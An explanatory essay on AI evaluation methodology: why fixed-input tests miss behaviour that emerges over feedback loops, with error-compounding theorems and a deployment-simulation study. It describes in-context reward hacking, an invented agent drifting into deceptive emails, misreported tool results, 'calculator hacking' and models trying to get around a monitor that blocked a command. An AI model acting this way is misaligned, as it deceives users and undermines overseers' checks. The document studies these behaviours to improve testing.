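# Why fixed-input evaluations of AI models miss the effects of feedback loops

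## Fixed tests, feedback rounds and closed loops

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that reads text and writes replies. To evaluate a model, an evaluator gives it inputs and scores its outputs. In a fixed-input evaluation, the evaluator chooses every input before the model runs, so the model's outputs can't change them. In a closed-loop evaluation, the model's outputs help determine its later inputs.

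The difference matters because models now do much of their work in loops. A coding assistant edits a program, reads the error messages and edits again. A customer-service assistant answers a question, and the customer's next message depends on the answer. If a behaviour arises only over several such rounds, a test with fixed inputs will not show it, however many inputs the test has.

### How a fixed test produces a score

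A benchmark is a standard set of test items, each a question or problem with some way of telling a good answer from a bad one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, treats a multiple-choice question as the typical item. The evaluator sends the model the item, takes one reply and compares it with the answer key. Such a test is single-turn, meaning the score depends on one reply to one input, however long the input is. For example, a test that gives a model a 300-page contract and asks one question about it is still single-turn.

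If each item's result s is 1 or 0, the accuracy over n items is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, so a model that gets 300 of 400 items right scores 75%. If the evaluator treats the 400 items as a sample from a larger pool, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of n, or about 2.2 percentage points here. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, says that such a score may represent either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these 400 questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions like them. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions of the same sort, and the situations a model gets into through its own actions may not be of that sort.

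Single-turn tests were the main method for evaluating earlier language models, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. They remain common for good reasons. They are easy to score, since a few lines of code can check most answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though it grants that they cannot serve every purpose. Single-turn tests are also repeatable, because each new version of a model can be given the same items, and they make models comparable. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) criticises static tests but concedes that a fixed input and a single reference answer put every model in the same standard setting. As in any controlled experiment, only the thing under study changes. A closed loop loses part of this advantage, because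 two models that act differently will soon be reading different things.

### What happens in a feedback round

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the programmer's request and some standing instructions into the model's input. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run the tests. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the request and the result to the end of the earlier input, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model reads that two tests still fail, requests an edit and then another test run, and continues in this way until it writes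 a final message to the programmer.

In one feedback round, the model acts, the world or a user responds, and the response enters the model's next input. A trajectory is the whole sequence of inputs, outputs and responses in one run. A conversational turn can contain many rounds. In Codex, a turn lasts from the programmer's message to the model's closing message, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls within it.

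The model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how it turns input into output) stay the same between rounds. Its context, the text it reads, changes. In Codex, each new input begins with the exact text of the previous one, so the model reads its earlier requests, including the mistaken ones, each time it writes. (When the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.) The files on the programmer's machine also persist, so an edit made in round two affects the test results in round three. Any difference in the model's behavior between rounds one and ten therefore comes from what it has read or from randomness in how it writes.

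A model's induced distribution is the distribution of situations it encounters, over many runs, because of its own earlier actions. A model that edits code carelessly will spend much of its time working on half-broken programs that a more careful model seldom encounters.

### Proxy scores and reward hacking

The programmer in this example wants a correct program, and the test results serve as a proxy score. A proxy score is a measurable signal that people ask or lead a model to raise, as a stand-in for what they want. Programs that pass the tests are usually correct. But a model could write code that recognises the numbers used in the tests and returns the expected answers, while the program stays broken for all other numbers. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score in a way that defeats its purpose.

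The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives numerical rewards for its outputs and its weights are adjusted to favour outputs that earn more. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives the standard account, in which the model learns to exploit loopholes in the proxy reward without solving the underlying task. But a model can also optimise for a proxy after training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) observes that models with fixed weights still adapt their outputs over time through context and feedback loops. Reward hacking that develops during use, through the contents of the model's input, is called in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits this term to 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues.

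Chen and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the programmer's loop. A model writes a program for a set problem. Sixteen hidden tests and four public tests check the program. The hidden tests are all correct, but the researchers have deliberately made two of the public tests wrong. The model's first program is right, so it passes all the correct tests and fails the two wrong ones. The harness then reports one of those failures to the model, which rewrites its program as if the test were correct. The new version passes that test but fails most of the hidden ones.

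An evaluator who scored only the first reply would have recorded a success. "Hacking" may not be the best word for a model that treated a faulty test as correct, and because the researchers planted the error, we can't tell from the example how often this happens in ordinary work. The example does show the mechanism in isolation, since the proxy score rose and the program got worse without any change to the model's weights.

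Papers use the term "in-context reward hacking" differently, so comparing their counts is risky. *LCO* (2026), a paper on safer agents, uses a language model to label each run for this behaviour. The labelling instructions cover any run in which the agent optimises the given goal with unintended or harmful side effects, or tries to, even if the attempt is blocked or ends harmlessly. The instructions don't require the behaviour to have developed over several rounds.

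### Five kinds of test

Tests of language models differ in how far a model's behaviour shapes the inputs. Roughly in order, from least to most:

1. One fixed prompt. The model reads a settled input and replies once.
2. A fixed multi-turn script. Someone has written or recorded the user's lines in advance, and the model answers them one after another.
3. A recorded prefix with a new reply. The model receives the earlier part of a conversation that has already taken place and writes only the next reply.
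4. A loop with simulated users or tools. Something on the other side reads what the model did and responds to it.
5. Observation in real use. The users, the tools and the consequences are real.

Fixed scripts and feedback loops can both produce long conversations, so they are easy to confuse. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of whether models keep to a user's changing instructions, runs for 50 turns without giving the model any feedback. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a more instructive case. Its 1,925 tasks come from the records of a cloud-computing company's support desk, each from a real ticket that ended in a solution. Within each ticket, Yu and colleagues marked checkpoints where the support worker had to take an important step, such as working out what the customer meant, calling a diagnostic tool or giving the fix.

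At a checkpoint, the model under test receives the conversation so far and the customer's recorded message, and it writes a reply. A second language model judges whether this reply covers the key content of what the support worker wrote. The judge was right on 91% of 141 cases labelled by human experts. If the reply also covers what the worker wrote at the next checkpoint, the model gets credit for skipping a step. A checker, also a language model, then decides whether a customer could sensibly send the next recorded message after the model's reply. If so, the dialogue continues with the model's own reply in the history; otherwise, the run ends.

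Yu and colleagues call this evaluation dynamic, and it partly is, because the model's own words accumulate in its context and its replies affect which recorded message comes next and when the run stops. But the model cannot make the customer say anything new. If it recommended the wrong setting, a real customer would try that setting and come back with a new error message, and the model would have to deal with the problem it had caused. The recorded customer can't do this, so the run ends unless an existing message happens to fit. The tool results are also recorded rather than live. CirrusBench is multi-turn, but it belongs with the fixed tests because it lacks the half of the feedback round in which the world responds to the model.

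On its first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 45.8% of the tickets with one checkpoint and 5.3% of those with five or more. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to early errors that compound. That may be right, but a longer ticket also requires more replies that match the record, and a sensible reply could also end the run if it took the conversation somewhere the original never went. Still, the recordings have the advantage of coming from real customers, who sent muddled messages and cluttered screenshots. Yu and colleagues suspect that tests with invented customers overstate how well models perform.

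A recorded prefix doesn't fit neatly into the order above. The model under test did not shape it, but it records a feedback loop between another model and a user or tool. Resampling keeps a recorded prefix and has a different model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use this method at OpenAI on real conversations, and in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* they call it a "single-turn approximation" of a model's release. *One Battle After Another* (2025) notes that static logs allow a controlled comparison but leave out how a model's earlier replies influence the conversation. Results can also depend on which model produced the log. When *TurnFlow* (2026), a test of how well models keep track of a user's situation, scored models on histories from other models, the results changed by large amounts in both directions.

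A closed-loop test needs something that can respond to the model. In conversation, this is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) runs both static and interactive tests of routers, programs that choose which of several models should answer each message. In the static test, nine models have already answered every turn of 3,996 recorded conversations and a judge has rated the answers, so scoring a router's choice only requires looking up a rating. In the interactive test, a simulated user reads the chosen model's reply and either writes the next question or ends the conversation. A reply that asks for clarification may lead to quite different later turns from one that completes the task at once, and no table of stored ratings can cover every such branch.

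Responses to the model can change a test's difficulty as well as its path. *TurnFlow* also compared a simulated user with fixed templates that delivered the same information on schedule, and models scored 7.0 points higher with the templates. This is probably because the simulated user, unlike the templates, leaves things out, rephrases them, or brings them up at a time that depends on what the model has just said.

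When a model uses tools, the responses it gets may come from real software. SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic describes as a widely used coding test, gives an agent a real bug report from a public software project, then runs the project's own test suite on the agent's fix. The starting task is fixed, but the test is closed-loop because what the agent reads next depends on which files it opened, what it changed and which commands it ran. Closed-loop tests also let the evaluator score the actual outcome rather than the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader can check the database for the reservation. Larger tests of this kind put a model in charge of a whole simulated business.

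Observing a model in real use requires no simulator. Williams and colleagues predicted how often a new model would misbehave, then ran the same measurements on real traffic after its release. Real use also largely removes the cues behind evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access as a result. The report doesn't say what kinds of tests these were, so the episode is evidence against relying on pre-release testing alone, but it doesn't by itself show that fixed inputs were at fault. Models are also hardest to compare in real use, because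 no two will meet the same users with the same problems, and any damage they do there is real.

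## The argument that fixed inputs miss what a loop produces

The argument has four premises:

1. What a model does in a feedback round depends on its context.
2. After the first round, the context contains the model's own earlier outputs and the responses to them.
3. The evaluator chose the test inputs without running this model in this loop.
4. The harmful behaviour occurs mostly in contexts that the test inputs do not cover.

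If all four hold, the test score does not bound the rate of harm in use, so a model can score 0% on the test and still do harm often. The argument doesn't show that it will. Use may even be safer than the test, for example if the test consists of hostile prompts that few customers would send.

Premises 1 to 3 follow almost directly from the definitions of a feedback round and a fixed-input evaluation. The one exception is that an evaluator could run the model in the loop, save the contexts it reached and use them as a fixed test, at least until the next version of the model came out.

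Premise 4, about coverage, is an empirical claim, and it can be true of one model and task and false of another. Suppose a model insults one user in a thousand, whatever came before. A single-turn test would measure that rate correctly. Coverage also doesn't require identical wording: a test covers a context if it includes inputs that the model treats in the same way as far as harm is concerned. The claim is most plausible for in-context reward hacking, since a model can't exploit feedback before it has received any. (An evaluator could still write the feedback into a prompt by hand, which is the root of the objection that any context can become a fixed test.)

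### An invented example

Suppose a shop has an agent write the subject line of one marketing email a day. The agent and all its probabilities are invented. Each morning the agent reads its earlier subject lines and their click rates, then writes the next one. It starts with an accurate line, like "Spring sale begins Monday". After each email, it makes the next line one step more misleading with probability 0.4 and otherwise keeps it at the same level. After three such steps, it writes lines like "Problem with your order", which deceive customers and count as harmful.

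The fourth email is the first that can be harmful. It is harmful only if the agent has moved at all three opportunities so far, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. By the tenth email the agent has had nine opportunities, and the email is harmful if the agent has moved at least three times. The chances that it has moved zero, one or two times are 1.0%, 6.0% and 16.1%, so the chance of harm is 76.8%.

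| Emails in the run | Chance that the run includes a harmful email |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 17.9% |
| 7 | 45.6% |
| 10 | 76.8% |

A single-turn test in which the agent writes one subject line detects no harm. Repeating the test a million times wouldn't change that, because repetition only gives a more precise estimate of what the agent does on its first day. A closed-loop test also has to run long enough for the harm to appear, and one that stopped after three emails would miss it.

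The example assumes that the agent drifts and that it doesn't recover, both of which a real evaluation would have to test. The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If the daily probability were 0.1, the figure for ten emails would be 5.3%, and an agent that sometimes went back to honest subject lines would do better still.

### The fixed score and the loop score

Let h(c) be the expected harm of the model's output in context c, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the output depends on the context and the weights don't change, the same h applies in the test and in use. Let D be the distribution of test inputs. The fixed score is then

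F = E[h(c)], with c drawn from D.

Let dₜ be the distribution of contexts that the model meets in round t, over many runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define such distributions for machines that learn by copying an expert, and the average of d₁ to d_T is the model's induced distribution over T rounds. The loop score is

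L = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T, where Hₜ = E[h(c)] with c drawn from dₜ.

How far apart can F and L be? The total variation distance between two distributions, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of contexts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, use an equivalent definition: take any function with values between 0 and 1, compare its averages under the two distributions, and TV is the largest difference that any such function can produce. Since h is a function of this kind, Hₜ and F differ by at most TV(dₜ, D). Averaging over the rounds gives

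|L − F| ≤ (TV(d₁, D) + TV(d₂, D) + … + TV(d_T, D)) / T.

If the average distance is 0.1, a model with a fixed score of 2% has a loop score of at most 12%, but if the distance is 1, the bound allows any loop score.

In the email example, describe each context by the number of steps the agent has taken, and let the test consist of fresh requests, with no steps. The agent is still at its honest starting point in round t with probability 0.6ᵗ⁻¹, so the distance in that round is 1 − 0.6ᵗ⁻¹. Over ten rounds the average is 0.75. The fixed score is 0%, so the loop score could be as high as 75%. It is in fact 30%. The bound is loose because it counts every day on which the agent has moved at all, and one or two steps do no harm. (The 30% is an average per email, whereas the 77% is the chance that a run of ten includes at least one harmful email. Both are legitimate measures of harm in the loop, but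 they answer different questions.)

We chose to describe contexts by the number of steps because comparing them as raw text would make the bound useless for almost any loop. No context from the second day onward would match a fresh request, so the distance would be 1 from then on. Contexts in use always differ from those in the test, so the difference matters only if it changes h.

### Older forms of the argument

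Statisticians study a similar gap as performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with parameters θ, and they call the model's expected loss on that distribution its performative risk, PR(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey, split this risk in two:

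PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Here φ is the model that was in use when someone collected the data. The term before the bracket is a fixed score, and the bracket is what the fixed score leaves out. This makes the premise about the choice of inputs more precise. Even last week's data from real customers describe conditions under the old model if those customers were dealing with it. The basic theory simplifies the feedback loop by giving each model a single distribution that doesn't change from round to round.

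The split also shows a weakness of loop scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can lower its risk by predicting better or by steering people towards a state where its risk is lower. If the email agent's deceptive lines drove sceptical readers to unsubscribe, its click rate among the remaining readers could rise. An evaluator who watched only the click rate would think the agent had improved.

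Goodhart's law is the related idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as just a restatement of Goodhart's law. Deploying a model can change the data even when nobody is trying to raise a score.

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. In the 1970s, governments used statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. These models forecast well over the short term, but Lucas argued that this record was no evidence for the policy simulations. Households and firms act partly on what they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that economists had estimated under the old one. Recorded user messages have the same defect as evidence about a new model, because users wrote them in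 response to something other than that model's output.

Prediction can still work when feedback is present. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern concluded roughly the opposite about economic forecasts in 1928, because publishing a forecast alters the outcome. But in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after publication. The forecaster has to take the response into account, which an evaluator with fixed inputs doesn't do.

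### How much a model's own words matter

A model's output depends on its context, but this dependence could be too weak to matter. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured it with a task that needs almost no skill. Each model was given a list of words with a number for each word. On every turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of getting every step right fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would still have had an 86% chance after 15 turns.

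Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models' own mistakes contributed to the decline by writing artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measuring accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so some of the decline came from length. It fell further as they added errors, and larger models were no better protected. But "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected by earlier mistakes. These models also read their own earlier outputs, so the argument's near-definitional premises can hold whether or not a model's errors lead to more errors.

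Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited real conversation histories instead of writing artificial ones. They gave five models tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising, with a simulated user who revealed each task piece by piece. Then they replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller sample, placeholders as long as the original replies had nearly the same effect, so the shorter text alone doesn't explain the gain.

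That average is small, but the individual results vary a good deal. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Chance may account for some of the improvements, because they had picked conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each. The experiment also leaves out half of the loop, since the recorded user couldn't react to the altered replies.

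A model's own history can also help it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, compared histories that models had written themselves with fixed ones. In one of its six categories, models usually did better with a fixed history, even one with the substance of the assistant's replies removed, which suggests that their own intermediate replies had been misleading them. In another category, removing the assistant's replies often lowered scores, apparently because models had been using them as notes. So a model may score higher or lower in a loop than on fixed inputs, and the premises about context don't determine which.

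*TurnFlow* offers more direct evidence about coverage. For scenarios that a model consistently failed in conversation, *TurnFlow* put all the user's facts and the final question into one prompt. Many of the failures then became passes, while scenarios that the model had passed in conversation mostly remained passes. A single-turn test with the same information would have missed many of the failures. One reason seems to be that models commit gradually. A model that recognised a project's limits at the start could still end up writing a plan for something impossible when the user asked for one small extension after another. It was more likely to object when it saw all the demands together. However, a single tidy prompt differs from a conversation in more than the absence of the model's own replies, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

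### Histories borrowed from elsewhere

*CONFETTI* (2025) tests how well models call software functions during a conversation. Before each turn, it gives the model a recording of the conversation so far, including correct earlier calls. The paper acknowledges that the model can imitate these calls, so its scores on later turns may be too high. In real use, the model would have only its own earlier calls to imitate, including any wrong ones.

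*TurnFlow* found the large changes with borrowed histories in pairs of models where one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. When the failing model received the passing model's conversation and wrote only the final reply, it passed 62.5% of the time. When the passing model received the failing model's conversation, it failed 60.4% of the time. No result changed when a model received its own earlier conversation. Exchanging only the user's messages changed 45.8% and 54.2% of results in the two directions, compared with 3.6% when a model received the user messages from its own earlier run.

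These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary exchange because the pairs were chosen for their disagreement. Overall pass rates changed much less, from 32.5% when models wrote only the final reply to 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with the live simulated user. Borrowed histories may therefore give a fair idea of how hard a set of scenarios is, but not of whether a particular model would have run into problems.

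### How a small error can grow

The best-known mathematical result about this gap comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert. The expert's situations correspond to fixed test inputs, and the situations that the learner's own actions lead to are its induced distribution. Suppose that the learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the expert's situations, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues restate a 2010 theorem by Ross and Bagnell that, over T steps, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, whereas one might have expected a bound of Tε.

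Rajaraman and colleagues explain where the square comes from. By step t, the chance that the learner has already made a mistake is roughly tε, where ε is the chance of a mistake on a single step. In the worst case, the learner never recovers, because it has seen no demonstration of how to, and it incurs the full cost on every later step. The expected cost of step t is then about tε, and the sum over all T steps, ε + 2ε + … + Tε, is about T²ε/2.

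For exact numbers, Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) + 1/2.

This is the arithmetic of a task in which one slip puts the learner out of step, and all its later answers are wrong until a second slip happens to put it right. With ε = 0.01, a tester who always supplied the correct previous item would find that the learner is right 99% of the time. Left to work from its own answers, it does much worse:

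| Steps (T) | Mistakes at a constant 1% (Tε) | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Worst-case limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |

At first, doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the number of mistakes. Over 100 steps, the same learner has an error rate of 1% on fixed inputs and 29% in a loop.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound without the square of T, which applies when ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The extra loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. Their training method, DAgger, relies on this result. It lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each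 situation the learner reached, and trains on the answers.

A model can even score well on fixed inputs because of the same habit that causes trouble in the loop. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so repeating the previous action predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road, the previous action is the car's own, so after braking once by mistake, the car keeps braking.

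### Why the growth is not inevitable

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a machine can learn from fixed demonstrations without the quadratic penalty. They consider training that minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual action. Developers train language models on text in the same way. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the set Π of candidate models includes one that matches the expert exactly, then after n demonstrations the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

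8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward available in a run. The number of steps appears only through R, so if each step can earn up to 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to T. This holds if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it has separate parameters for every step, there is more to learn and the square can return.

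The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from the expert, it is on the expert's path, so the chance that it ever departs is the same whether we check it against recorded demonstrations or let it run by itself. Its extra cost can't exceed that chance multiplied by R. If a learner errs independently on 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. The tester in Kääriäinen's example would have seen the problem from that figure, but didn't from the 1% average. In principle, a fixed test can bound what happens in a loop if it checks complete trajectories and counts a single departure as a failure. Such a test is seldom practical for conversation, because two good replies rarely match word for word and nearly every run would count as a departure.

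The older theorem still holds, and T²ε remains the best general limit for a given per-step error rate. But Foster and colleagues show that good training can make the chance of any error in a trajectory small, so that the worst case doesn't arise. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game support this, because performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the runs got longer. In simple text-generation experiments the results were largely the same, though less clear-cut.

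It is uncertain how far the reply extends to real language models, because its conditions are demanding. People don't continue the same sentence in the same way every time, and Foster and colleagues prove that for experts who vary, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of T. The reply also assumes that some candidate model can match the expert exactly, which is doubtful. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when none can, as may well be true of a limited model trained on all the text on the internet. Errors then build up again, and the trained model can be worse than the best available one at reproducing whole sequences, by a factor that grows with their length. The paper proves that no training method that adds up losses step by step can avoid this in general. Other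 methods could in theory, but they would need far more computation.

All these theorems concern imitation. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs, which gives the models practice in situations they created themselves. The theorems don't establish how much error growth is left after that training.

Spencer and colleagues ask how well the fixed data cover the situations the learner will meet, which is a more useful way to think about a particular test. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner reaches a situation and how often the expert does. If C is finite, the extra cost of plain imitation is at most TCuε, which can be far below T²ε. If the learner reaches situations that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. They also found that plain imitation did very well on the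 standard imitation benchmarks of the time because they were easy, so those benchmarks could not show errors compounding, even though practitioners had seen the problem on real roads.

The same ratio limits how far the loop score can exceed the fixed score. If no context is more than C times as common in the loop as in the test, then the loop score L is at most C times the fixed score F. With a fixed score of 0.1% and C = 5, the loop score is at most 0.5%. For a single-turn test of the email agent, C is infinite, because the test never includes a history with three misleading steps. If the test inputs were instead divided equally among histories with no steps, one step, two steps, and three or more, the fixed score would be 25% and C would be about 1.2. That limits the loop score to 30%, which is its true value over ten emails. But to work out C, the evaluator has to know how often the agent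 reaches each kind of history, and the surest way to find out is to run the agent in its loop.

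## The objection that every round can be written down as a fixed prompt

A model's reply in round twenty is a reply to one input, which contains the text of the previous nineteen rounds. An evaluator could save that input and use it as a test item, and the model would reply to it just as it does in the loop, apart from random variation. A fixed-input evaluation could therefore reveal any misbehaviour that a loop can, if it contained the right inputs.

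The objection is correct, and the formulas for the fixed score F and the loop score L express it precisely. If an evaluator draws the test inputs from the model's induced distribution, then D is the average of d₁ to d_T, and F equals L. For the invented email agent, such a test would use equal numbers of histories from each of the ten days and give the true loop score of 30%. It could also recover the 77% chance that a run includes a harmful email, if the evaluator counted only the harmful replies that have no harmful email before them. These make up 7.7% of the items, and multiplying by ten days gives 77%.

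Ordinary tests miss the effects of feedback loops because testers choose the inputs independently of the loop. The objection therefore corrects a loose version of the argument, which blames these tests for scoring one reply at a time. A single reply to a well-chosen history can expose a problem that a long script misses.

### Where the inputs come from

The objection also takes for granted that the evaluator has the text of the first nineteen rounds, which somebody has to produce.

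An evaluator can write the history before a given round by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that begin just after a model has run into a barrier. In one, a second model that reviews risky commands has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older of the two models compared, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the other test, the barrier is something like an access error, and the corresponding figures were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. Both tests show that a prepared history can expose behaviour that depends on feedback.

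But the evaluators had to know which feedback to write. For the email agent, they would have had to guess that feedback on click rates would lead it by small steps to write "Problem with your order". Trying every history is impractical, because even if each round could go only two ways, there would be 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible histories before round twenty.

To save histories from a model's own runs, evaluators have to run the closed loop first, and again for each new version. Resampling takes less work because it borrows histories from another model's runs. Whether those histories are close enough to the model's own is an empirical question, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest study of it.

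### How the OpenAI study works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. From recent conversations with a released model, they pick user messages uniformly at random. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
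4. They add any new kinds to their list, freeze the instructions for the grader (a language model that labels replies), and measure how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same measurement to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The test samples by message, so a chosen message may be the first or the fiftieth in its conversation, and late rounds appear about as often in the test as in use.

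The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They involve the "Thinking" versions of four models, with roughly 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The users had all let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information. They also left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the main results concern ordinary chat.

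They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The grader labelled only the last reply in each conversation. Fifteen of the 20 categories occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of GPT-5.4's replies.

### How accurate the forecasts were

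Williams and colleagues first tested whether deployment simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They compared it with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

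Part of the gap comes from the extremism category. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so Challenging Prompts could not predict a direction there, which accounts for three of its six misses. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts is right seven times out of ten and the random sample nine times out of ten. The comparison also has little to do with feedback, because both tests take their inputs from real conversations. They differ in that one samples at random and the other selects hard cases, so the result mainly favours random sampling.

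Predicting the actual rates is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5×, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

The high correlation is weak evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because the categories' rates for GPT-5.4 range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Any forecast that correctly identifies the common behaviours will correlate well with the outcome. Based on the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

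Williams and colleagues tested that assumption formally. If the grader flags K of N sampled replies and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better on average (p = 0.66). It was most useful where something had changed. In the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, its forecast was the closer one eight times, and in the nine steadier categories only three times.

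Two categories show how much the forecasts varied in accuracy. GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The other category is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched. GPT-5.2's rate was 11 per 100,000. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

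Calculator hacking, a new kind of misbehaviour, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have exposed it before release. This is limited evidence about what such an audit would miss, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model's release they improved the simulation, and in April they registered a second set, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, which made the simulation look worse. The simulation did not beat the old rates by a significant margin in any of the three versions. Against rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts, the p-value went from 0.13 to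 0.006 and then, after the corrections, to 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation.

### How much of the error comes from borrowed histories

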